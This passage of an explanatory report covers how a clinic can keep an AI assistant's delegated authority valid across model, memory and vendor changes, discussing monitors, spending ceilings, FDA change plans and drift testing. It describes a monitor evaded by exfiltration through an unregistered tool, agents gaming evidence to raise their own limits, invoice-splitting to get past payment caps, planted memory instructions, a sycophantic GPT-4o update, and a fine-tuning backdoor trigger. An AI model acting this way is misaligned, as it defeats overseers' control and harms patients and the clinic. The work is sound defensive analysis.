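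The manager also sets the active authority, *P*, which is what the assistant may do at the moment. In January she might start with payments of up to $50. The software that runs the assistant can later propose a different *P*. A monitor, which is a program that checks the assistant's actions and that the assistant cannot alter, then cuts the proposal down to what *B* contains:

*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*

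The symbol ∩ denotes only what the two sets share. If the software proposes payments of up to $500 and access to laboratory results, the assistant may make payments of up to $200 and may not access laboratory results.

Reductions in *P* take effect at once. An increase requires evidence of a kind the manager specified beforehand, such as a month of correct payments. Exchanging one power for another also requires such evidence, because the assistant still gains a new power.

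Finally, the manager writes the transition envelope, the list of changes that the authorization can survive. A change outside the list suspends the authorization before the assistant's next protected action, even if that action is well under the ceiling. Suppose the envelope includes new models from the same vendor but not a change of vendor. If the vendor's next model requests $500 payments, the authorization continues, but the ceiling stays at $200. If a different vendor takes over, the authorization stops, even for a $20 invoice, because the manager never agreed to rely on that vendor.

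Good performance can be weak evidence for raising a limit. Suppose the assistant's payment limit rises from $50 to $200 after thirty correct payments. It could qualify by paying thirty trivial invoices, and anyone who had planted instructions in its memory could wait until the limit rose. Zhang and Zhang conclude that if an agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the only limit to rely on against an attacker is the ceiling, *B*. The manager should therefore set a $200 ceiling only if she could tolerate $200 payments from the first day. A lower limit is dependable only when raising it requires something the assistant cannot produce, such as her signature or an outside evaluator's report.

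For the same reason, they object to schemes in which a long record of success eventually removes the ceiling. If an agent can reach the last stage of such a scheme through its own conduct, it effectively has that stage's limits from the beginning.

Authority also tends to accumulate, because evidence that once justified a power does not go away. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing powers that the agent has not used for a while. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes but does not set a firmer limit, because the agent can earn the powers back the same way it first earned them.

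### Six kinds of change to look for

To write an envelope, the manager needs an idea of what could change. Zhang and Zhang identify six classes of change that can make an earlier authorization out of date. The responses below are the ones they consider typical, applied to the clinic.

| Class | Example at the clinic | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state: whatever selects the system's actions | The vendor replaces the model | Measure the system again; continue only if the envelope includes this change |
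| Capability: what the system can reach | Staff connect the assistant to laboratory results | Work out what it can now do; cut it back or ask for a limited new authorization |
| Delegation: who else acts for the system | The assistant passes supplier queries to another company's agent | Give the other agent only the authority that its part of the job needs |
| Task or phase: how serious the next step is | The assistant goes from drafting replies to sending them | Set different powers for each phase, with a check between them |
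| Trust context: which outside material guides the system | A supplier's remark becomes a stored rule | Record where stored material came from; restrict what the system may keep; review before serious actions |
| Enforcement: the safeguards around the system | A technician turns off the payment gateway | Stop; require someone with higher authority to approve changes to safeguards |

The classes overlap. For example, the supplier's remark changes the trust context when the assistant stores it and the control state when the assistant begins to follow it. The table therefore works better as a checklist than as a sorting system. A change listed in it does not automatically require re-authorization. The manager might, for instance, allow a new model but refuse any change to the gateway.

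Changes to safeguards deserve the strictest treatment. A new model may behave worse, but the gateway still blocks a $2,000 payment. If someone turns off the gateway, the manager loses her reason for tolerating the model's mistakes. An operator could easily overlook this change because the assistant itself stays the same.

### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to an agent can extend its effects beyond the ceilings its user has issued, provided certain assumptions hold. They call the result non-amplification. For an action *a* in a system whose current state is *S*, Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of protected effects that the action really has. Req(*a*) is the set of effects that the monitor takes the action to be requesting. The monitor allows the action only if the request lies within the active authority, which gives:

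Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Everything the action does was part of the request, the whole request was within the active authority, and all the active authority was within the ceiling. Every effect of the action was therefore within the ceiling, even if the model, memory or tools have changed in the meantime.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- **Every protected effect passes through the monitor.** If the assistant can also pay with a card saved on a supplier's website, the gateway's limit does not stop it.
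- **The monitor's view of each request is complete.** An action has no protected effects beyond those the monitor attributes to it.
- **All authority lies under a ceiling that the user issued.** This includes any authority that the agent passes to another agent.
- **The agent cannot alter the monitor.**

Once these assumptions hold, the proof takes only a few lines. Building a system in which they hold is harder, and Zhang and Zhang give an example of how one of them can fail. A coding agent may edit files and run tests but has no network access. The software around it then loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent runs an ordinary test and sends the output to an outside server. The monitor still uses the old description of the system, in which this is only a permitted test, so it allows the action. The agent can repeat this any number of times. Making the other assumptions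 stricter would not help, because the monitor's description would still be out of date.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows neither that a new model is fit to hold the authority, which the envelope is meant to establish, nor that an action serves the user's purpose. The assistant could pay a listed supplier $180 for goods that never arrived and still be under the ceiling.

Permitted actions can also add up to something that nobody permitted. An assistant that is allowed to read patients' messages and write to suppliers could reveal a patient's diagnosis to a supplier. Similarly, a large invoice split into smaller ones gets past the $200 limit. A more detailed version of the model lets the user limit the number of protected actions, but the clinic would also need a limit on total spending.

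Changes can combine in the same way. Installing a software component and then editing a setting may open a network connection that neither step would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves unsolved. An envelope that lists both steps as harmless would allow the combination, so it is safer for the monitor to also check, before each action, what the changed system could now do.

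Zhang and Zhang's argument is formal. They measured no deployed system, so they offer no evidence of how often authorizations go out of date in practice. They propose counting how often old permissions persist after a change, changed agents exceed them, harmless changes cause a suspension, and users have to approve again. Without such figures, the clinic cannot predict how many interruptions a given envelope would cause. They also have no general method for choosing the ceiling *B*, which protects very little if it is too high and interrupts useful work if it is too low.

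### The FDA's change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses change plans for medical software. A manufacturer can submit an AI device with a plan for changing it, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Congress added this option to the law in December 2022.

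The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025 to replace the 2024 version, explains these plans. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers do not have to submit a plan. The guidance's web page does not give the number of AI devices that have one.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary for the law firm Ballard Spahr, describe the three parts of a plan:

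- **The description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also covers how often they may happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results needed to pass and the way the update will reach users.
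- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first separately and then in combination with the others.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and lists this in the description of modifications. The protocol requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the retrained software might become less reliable for some groups of patients.

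If the description of modifications includes a change, and the manufacturer has carried it out using the protocol's methods and met the protocol's requirements, the manufacturer records the change and needs no new submission. Otherwise, it must assess the change under the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices, which will often require a new submission. The EU AI Act has a comparable exemption for changes that the provider determined in advance.

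The intensive-care example also shows how a successful change can fall outside a plan. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. Doctors might find that useful, but the plan includes no tests of prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the ability. In another example, a company retrains software that checks feeding tubes so that it also detects collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it still needs a submission because the plan doesn't list it.

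A listed change can still fall outside the authorization if the manufacturer doesn't test it as planned. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that carries out a planned retraining of software for recommending ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard, meaning a different way of establishing the right answers. The manufacturer then needs a new submission.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. It may repeat the tests only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Departing from an authorized plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can have such devices seized.

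The FDA limits the changes a manufacturer may put in a plan. They should be few, specific and testable, and they must keep the device within its intended use. In 2024, the agency proposed a further limit in draft guidance covering all kinds of devices. Under two of the FDA's approval routes, a plan could include changes that significantly alter an existing risk, but not changes that may introduce a new one, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). The clinic's manager could use the same rule. A new model may overlook urgent messages more or less often than the old one, but she has already considered that risk. Letting the assistant renew prescriptions would create a new kind of risk, so she should decide on it separately.

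### Which version to compare with

A change plan belongs to the version of the device the FDA authorized it with. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 version of the guidance, agency staff explained that a manufacturer who makes a significant change outside the plan must submit the changed device and establish the plan again. Changing the plan will also generally require a new submission. The clinic should adopt the same rule for its envelope. If the manager approves a system from a new vendor, the changes she accepted from the old vendor should not carry over unless she decides they should.

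The original version also matters for later devices. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device had a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

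The 2024 guidance applies similar reasoning to the tests within a plan, recommending that the manufacturer compare each modified device with both the original and the most recent version. Comparing only with the most recent version can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the clinic accepts any new model whose rate of catching urgent messages is no more than two percentage points below the previous model's. Five updates could take the rate from 98% to 88%, and each would pass. The second update would fail the same test against the January system.

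The clinic cannot copy the FDA's plan entirely. A device manufacturer decides what goes into its next version, so it can describe the change in advance. The clinic's manager knows only that the vendor will release another model. The FDA would be unlikely to accept a plan that covered "whatever the vendor releases next," because that is not a specific change. The manager therefore has to rely more on testing the result, on the ceiling and on keeping payments switched off until she has looked at the new model.

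She also lacks the FDA's legal powers. Her document binds the vendor only if the contract between them includes the same terms.

### The clinic's authorization on one page

The manager could have written the following authorization in January. The figures are invented, and in practice she would choose them with the nurses who handle urgent messages. The authorization covers only what the clinic delegates to the assistant, so patients would still need their own consent form.

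| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The assistant answers routine messages, books appointments and pays supplier invoices for this clinic. Nurses decide how urgent a patient's problem is. |
| 2. Approved system | The vendor's model version of January 12, with the instructions, tools and settings that the clinic saved on that date. |
| 3. Ceiling | Payments of up to $200 each, with no more than $600 a week in total and one payment a week to each supplier, and only to suppliers on the manager's list. Changes to the appointment calendar. Replies to patients who have written to the clinic. Nothing else. |
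| 4. Starting authority | Payments of up to $50. The manager may raise this to $200 in writing after checking a month of payments. |
| 5. Permitted changes | (a) Reworded instructions that are consistent with clauses 1 and 3. (b) Notes in memory about how patients prefer to be contacted. (c) A new model from the same vendor, after 14 days' notice, if it meets clause 6. It may not make payments until the manager signs. Any other change suspends this authorization. |
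| 6. Margins | Urgent messages: the January system sent 196 of 200 test messages to a nurse, and a new model must send at least 192. Routine messages: the January system made factual errors in 6 of 200 replies, and a new model may make them in no more than 10. Payments: in 100 test invoices, including split orders, no payment may break clause 3. |
| 7. Safeguards | A payment gateway that enforces clause 3, a log of every action, and a nurse who reads 20 replies a week. The assistant cannot change any of them. If one stops working, so does the part of the assistant's work that depends on it. |
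| 8. Expiry | December 31, or earlier if the manager withdraws the authorization. Continued use does not renew it. |

The weekly limits in clause 3 deal with the split invoices. If a supplier bills a $300 order as two payments of $150, the gateway lets the first one through and holds the second. The manager needs to confirm that the gateway can keep running totals, because one that checks each payment separately cannot enforce this clause.

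Clause 5 lists what may change and suspends the authorization if anything else changes. A list of forbidden changes would permit any change the manager had failed to imagine. Fine-tuning on the staff's past replies is not on Clause 5's list, so the clinic would have to ask the manager first. It would also have to check whether patients had agreed to that use of their correspondence.

The software needs to help enforce the rule about memory. Clause 5(b) does not allow the assistant to keep a supplier's remark about invoices, because it is not a contact preference, but a written rule alone will not stop the assistant from keeping it. The software should label each note with its source and hold any note that is not a contact preference until a member of staff approves it. If the vendor cannot provide this, someone at the clinic will have to read through the memory regularly and delete what does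 not belong there.

Clause 6 separates urgent and routine messages because a combined score could hide a dangerous change. The January system handled 390 of the 400 test messages correctly, or 97.5%. Suppose a new model makes no errors on the routine messages but sends only 186 of the 200 urgent ones to a nurse. Its combined score is 386, or 96.5%, only one percentage point lower. But it fails under clause 6 because it missed 14 urgent messages, compared with 4 for the January system.

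The clinic must keep the test messages away from the vendor and out of any fine-tuning. A model that has trained on the test can score well without having improved, which is why the FDA asks manufacturers to separate test data from training data. Two hundred messages may be too few to tell a real decline from chance, so the manager should choose the size of the test when she sets the margin.

Different clauses need different checks. The gateway's settings show whether clause 3 is in force, and comparing the instructions with the saved files reveals any changes. Clause 1 is harder to check because no setting records whether the assistant has begun to judge urgency for itself. The nurse who reads the weekly sample is most likely to notice, and she needs a copy of the page to know what to look for.

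Kadaboina's proposal includes a drafting rule that would help when the manager revises the page. Each clause keeps its number as long as its meaning stays the same. If the meaning changes, the clause gets a new number and nobody reuses the old one. A reviewer can then see which terms have changed since January without comparing every sentence.

The weakest point is clause 5(c), which depends on the vendor giving notice. The manager should put the 14 days into the contract, along with a right to keep using the old model while she tests the new one. If the vendor refuses, she can watch the model's identifier for changes, but the vendor may change the model without changing the identifier, so she would also have to run the tests in clause 6 on a regular schedule.

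## Finding out whether the system's behavior has changed

Suppose the clinic's software logs the model's identifier every morning, and the identifier has not changed since January. How much the manager can infer from this depends on which company's model the vendor uses and what that company may change without changing the identifier.

### What a version name guarantees

The vendor's software reaches the model through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. Every request includes a model name. Some names refer to one fixed version, often called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the AI company redirects to a newer model when it releases one.

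Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the firmest guarantee. Its policy, set out in *Model IDs and versioning*, is never to change a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under an existing identifier. An updated model gets a new identifier. The guarantee doesn't cover the aliases that Anthropic accepts for some older models. It also doesn't cover the software around the model, so Anthropic may change the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety, and the procedure that picks each word of a reply. Anthropic considers such a change the most likely cause if a customer notices odd behavior under an unchanged identifier.

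Google makes a weaker promise. In July 2026 it described its "stable" Gemini models as ones that "usually don't change", and gave Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example. On October 8, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. The same day it redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor that had asked for a stable model would have kept receiving replies under the old name from a model it might never have tested.

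OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for one of its leading models, says that OpenAI offers snapshots so that a model's behavior will "remain consistent". But the only name listed there is "gpt-6-astra", with no date. Anthropic's newer identifiers are also undated but still fixed, so the missing date doesn't show whether "gpt-6-astra" is fixed, and the vendor has to ask OpenAI.

Even a fixed version is available only while the company keeps running it. The table compares the retirement rules in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* with those OpenAI and Google Cloud published in 2026.

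| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with an error |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants; perhaps two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Google Cloud | No stated minimum; Google sets a date after releasing the next stable version | Typically fail with an error |
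| Google's Gemini API | At least two weeks for previews | Google has redirected some to a newer model |

An error is better for a grantor than a redirection, because it stops the assistant until somebody chooses a replacement. A redirected request lets the work continue with a model that nobody at the clinic has approved.

The notice periods also offer less protection than they appear to. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons, and in October 2026 it gave three months' notice for two dated versions of GPT-4o, an older model. The AI company notifies its customer, which here is the vendor, so the manager finds out only if the vendor tells her. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it.

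### Release notes and outside checks

Release notes announce new products more reliably than they describe changes to existing ones. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine AI companies on how openly they report changes to models already in use. Eight published release notes, but no more than four documented changes in the behavior of existing versions, and only two pointed out the changes that mattered for safety. In one of their examples, the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months across ten documented releases. Users could have followed these changes by reading the notes, but not by checking the name alone.

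None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the company's safety report. One person scored the companies and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards, but they could examine only public documents and ordinary API responses. A company may therefore keep better records than its score suggests, but the manager can't see those records either.

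OpenAI has returned a short code with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it, so a new code can indicate a change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same request, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and each code appeared in less than a fifth of a name's replies. Something behind the fixed names was plainly changing or rotating. However, the codes don't show that the replies got better or worse, and suspending the assistant at every new code would keep it offline most of the time. OpenAI has since marked the feature as outdated.

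The evidence that behavior itself changes under a fixed name is thinner. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a dated version of GPT-4o scored agents that adapt to their scores. Its preferences strongly influenced the agents in eight runs in May 2026, but the measured influence was exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. It may have, but a fault in the experiment could also have produced the zeros, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), in a small manual comparison of Claude models, describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. A single failure may be ordinary variation.

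Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, offers a better check. It identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm that today's version matches the one she tested. Ristea and Mavroudis describe another, called attestation, in which the AI company runs the model inside a protected part of the hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the configuration. Both checks depend on the provider's cooperation, which a small clinic cannot compel.

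The clinic can still test the assistant itself, if the contracts allow it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it. A clinic checking its own assistant is hardly a competitor, but the manager should get written permission to test.

### How far an update can move behavior

Researchers noticed early that a model's behavior could change within a few months. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version also added formatting marks around its code that a person would hardly notice but that stopped some programs from running.

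OpenAI has published an unusually full account of a GPT-4o update that went wrong, though the model's name stayed the same. In April 2025 GPT-4o was running in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday staff clearly saw the problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

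OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI went ahead because of the good results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and admitted that its release notes had said too little about what had changed.

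The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A clinic that compared the two versions only on factual questions might have missed this change. Its test would have needed to include patients who argue, such as one who insists that her chest pain is only indigestion and wants the assistant to agree.

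Models released in 2026 can differ just as sharply from their predecessors. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, using the same form and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, rated 82% of the papers in the main sample as worth accepting, compared with 12% for Opus 5.5, released in September. In a larger test on 183 randomly chosen papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between those two versions. An earlier and a later Gemini model differed by 53 points on 60 papers. When any of these four models reviewed the main sample of 24 papers a second time, its verdict changed on at most five.

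Guo then told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, but the gap was still 79 points. The two versions largely agreed about which papers were better. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The later model had mostly become stricter. If the clinic's software forwards only messages above a fixed score, a new model could send far fewer of them to a nurse even if it ranked them in the same order of urgency.

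An accuracy check would have missed most of this. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12, but when another model checked the weaknesses against the papers, it found support for similar shares, 83% and 87%.

Guo's results don't show which version was right. Human reviewers rated 31% of the main sample's reviews as acceptances, which lies between the two versions' rates, and Guo plans to compare the models with the conference's decisions on December 16. Not every new version brings a large shift. Five of eleven comparisons between consecutive generations showed a change of no more than 12 points. The manager can't tell from the release of a new version whether its behavior has shifted a lot.

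### Fine-tuning that reaches beyond its subject

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that never appear in the training examples. If the clinic fine-tunes a model on staff replies about appointments, tests that cover only appointments could miss changes in how it handles other subjects.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of harmless everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 6% to over 30%.

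In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

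The flawed code alone did not cause this. Training on the same code did not produce the effect when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the deception as well as the code. In another variant, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave alarming answers when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally otherwise, so it would have passed a test that did not include the phrase.

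Both experiments used models that are now old, and a newer model may be much less affected. The staff's past replies are not sabotage, but they may include habits that no one meant to teach, such as brushing off a patient who writes too often. After fine-tuning, the manager should repeat the whole test, including the parts that have nothing to do with appointments.

### Memory and the company an agent keeps

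Memory can weaken an agent's safeguards without any further training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent store and reuse records of its earlier work. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from about 99% to about 54%. They also describe a customer-service agent that stored a record of refunds earning high ratings and then gave refunds too readily.

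Deleting the stored material may not undo the damage. If the assistant has created a payment routine based on a supplier's remark, deleting the remark may leave the routine in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of 683 papers by Chen, Feng and colleagues, found far more research on controlling what enters an agent's memory, and how the agent uses it, than on repairing what the agent has already built from it.

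The clinic should therefore test the assistant with a copy of its current memory, since no patient uses it with an empty one. Running the same messages with that memory and with an empty one shows whether memory causes a difference in behavior. If staff delete anything from the memory, they should test again after the assistant has been back in use for a few weeks.

Chen and colleagues note that unsafe influence can also spread from one agent to another. For example, a supplier's agent might tell the clinic's assistant that other clinics get around their payment limits by splitting invoices, and the assistant might begin to do the same.

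A version check would not detect the change in behavior because the model would be the same before and after, and a test of the assistant on its own could miss it too. If the assistant exchanges messages with suppliers' agents, some of its tests should include another agent that proposes splitting an invoice or reports having done so elsewhere.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the clinic audits 1,000 tasks from the January assistant and 1,000 from the June one, and finds 20 errors in the first set and 30 in the second. The measured error rate has risen from 2% to 3%, but some or all of that rise could be chance, because a different 1,000 tasks from each version would have given somewhat different counts.

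A 95% confidence interval shows how much room there is for chance. It comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* separate tasks, the interval for the rise is approximately:

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The square root is 0.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points. The June assistant may make slightly fewer errors than the January one, or more than twice as many.

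The audit neither showed harm nor ruled it out. A vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", but the same would be true of almost any update after a small enough test. An authorization should require a non-inferiority test, in which the whole interval must lie below the largest rise the manager will accept. If that is one point, the update fails, because the interval extends to 2.4. The clinic's own margins are raw counts out of 200 messages, with no interval, so a model that really misses 6% of urgent messages would still pass about one time in seven.

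Larger samples help, but they need to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, the clinic would need the following number of tasks for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 3,800

Even if the update changed nothing and both versions had an error rate of 2%, the clinic would need to test each version on about 3,100 tasks to have the same chance of meeting the one-point margin.

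Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, since neither can get an easier set by luck. Guo compared models this way. Suppose both versions of the assistant answer the same 1,000 stored messages, and the June version gets 12 wrong that the January version got right, but gets two right that the January version got wrong. The totals are again 20 errors for January and 30 for June, but the interval for the increase in the error rate now runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The clinic can be fairly confident that the June version is worse, but it still can't say that the error rate rose by no more than one point.

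Severe errors are harder to measure because they should almost never happen. If the audit finds none in 1,000 tasks, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tasks to get an approximate 95% upper limit. A clinic that handles 2,000 messages a month might therefore have as many as six severe errors a month even though the audit found none. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks without a severe error. The clinic can't run a test that large for every update, so for its worst errors it has to rely on safeguards such as the nurse who decides what is urgent.

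### Counting the outcomes that changed

An error rate can also stay level while individual outcomes change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes counting the requests that two consecutive versions handle differently:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. *D* is the probability that the next version does something else.

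Suppose the June assistant handles 28 of 400 stored messages differently from the January one, so *D* is 7%. Before drawing a conclusion, the manager needs to know how often the January assistant's handling of the same messages differs between runs. Language models often vary their replies to an identical request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions, repeated runs of the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. If two runs of the January assistant differ on 12 of the 400 messages, the update probably accounts for only some of the 28 changes.

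A nurse can read all 28 in an afternoon and decide which are improvements. But *D* doesn't measure changes in what the assistant writes when it still answers the same messages, so someone also has to check the replies. The sycophantic GPT-4o would have answered most of the same questions as before, but with worse advice.

### Why the comparison has to go back to the baseline

Small declines are hard to detect one at a time, and they can add up even when every update passes a comparison with the previous version. Suppose the January assistant makes errors on 2% of tasks, and the manager accepts any update that raises the error rate by no more than one percentage point. If each of the next ten updates raises it by half a point, the manager will accept all ten, and the error rate will reach 7%.

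| Version | True error rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Update 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Update 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Update 10 | 7.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

Every update met the manager's rule, but by the tenth, the assistant makes three and a half times as many errors as the version she authorized. If she had compared each update with the January version, the third would have failed.

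The table uses true error rates, but the clinic can only estimate them from samples, which makes changes harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% with 80% power would take nearly 14,000 tasks for each version, so a test of each small step would usually find nothing. Detecting the full rise from 2% to 7% takes only about 270 tasks for each version. A small clinic therefore has a realistic chance of noticing the accumulated change if it still has something from January to compare with.

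The company that makes the January model may retire it long before the tenth update. While the model is still running, the clinic should save the test messages, the assistant's replies and memory, and the scoring instructions on its own computers, since testing services close too. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its evaluation tools and told customers to move to another product.

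Saved replies are useful only if the clinic can still score them the same way. Many organizations have a second AI model do the scoring, and that model also gets updated. If Opus 4.6 had scored the January replies and Opus 5.5 the June ones, a stricter Opus 5.5 could make an unchanged assistant look much worse, and a more lenient one could hide a real decline. The clinic should have the same model score both sets together, without labels showing which month each reply came from, and have a nurse check a sample.

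Comparing each update with the previous version is still a useful extra check. Suppose one update cuts errors from 2% to 1% and the next raises them to 2.5%. The error rate is then only half a point higher than in January, but it is 1.5 points higher than in the previous version, so something has clearly gone wrong. The clinic may be able to avoid the loss of accuracy by asking the vendor to fix the problem.

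### When the average looks fine

In a multilingual town, an update might improve the assistant for most patients but make it much worse for a few. Suppose 100 of the clinic's 1,000 test messages are in Spanish.

| Messages | January errors | June errors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in English | 18 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 in Spanish | 2 (2%) | 11 (11%) |
| All 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |

The overall error rate is unchanged, but Spanish-speaking patients now receive more than five times as many mistaken replies. The update would pass any test that only checks whether the overall rate stays within a margin.

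An average can also hide differences between kinds of work, so the clinic scores urgent and routine messages separately. *Test Before You Deploy* compared several Claude models on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required data in a set format went wrong more often. One model wrote its program in the wrong programming language.

The manager should decide which groups to report separately before she sees any results. Likely candidates are patients who write in another language, older patients, and parents writing about a child. Small groups should make up a larger share of the test than they do of ordinary messages, because even a perfect score on 100 Spanish messages would not rule out an error rate as high as about 3%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed and she compares twenty groups at the usual 95% confidence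 level, about one will appear to differ by chance. A bad result for one group is a reason to pause the update for that group and test more of its messages before concluding that the model is at fault.

### What the old tests leave out

Suppose the January model could not read photographs and the June model can. The clinic's 400 stored messages contain no photographs, so the June model could match the January model on every one. Then a patient sends a picture of a rash, and the assistant says it looks like eczema. The manager has never tested or authorized anything like this, and she could not have learned from her test results that the assistant would do it.

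*RADE* recommends testing every update on two sets of requests, a permanent one that allows comparison over time and a fresh one that reflects new conditions. For the fresh set, the clinic could use recent messages with names removed and ask a nurse to spend an hour trying to get the new model to do things the old one couldn't. The nurse could start with the vendor's list of new features, although a model may have abilities that its maker did not advertise.

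Fresh material also protects against models that have seen the test. Guo found that Opus 5.5 could name the first author of 27 published conference papers from their titles alone. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it said it recognized; at its usual rate, it would have accepted about five. A new model's high score on a public test may partly reflect this kind of memory, so the clinic's private messages are better evidence of how the model handles the clinic's work.

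When the fresh set reveals a new ability, the manager has no January result to compare it with. The clinic should switch the ability off until she decides whether to authorize it. If the vendor provides no switch, a nurse should handle those messages in the meantime.

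## Existing tests for when a change needs fresh approval

Once the clinic has compared the June assistant with the January one, someone has to decide whether the differences require fresh approval from the manager, the patients or a regulator. Medical researchers face this question whenever a long-running study changes, and so do companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union. Both groups have tests to apply, but much of the difficulty lies in deciding what words such as "major" and "substantial" mean.

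### When researchers ask participants again

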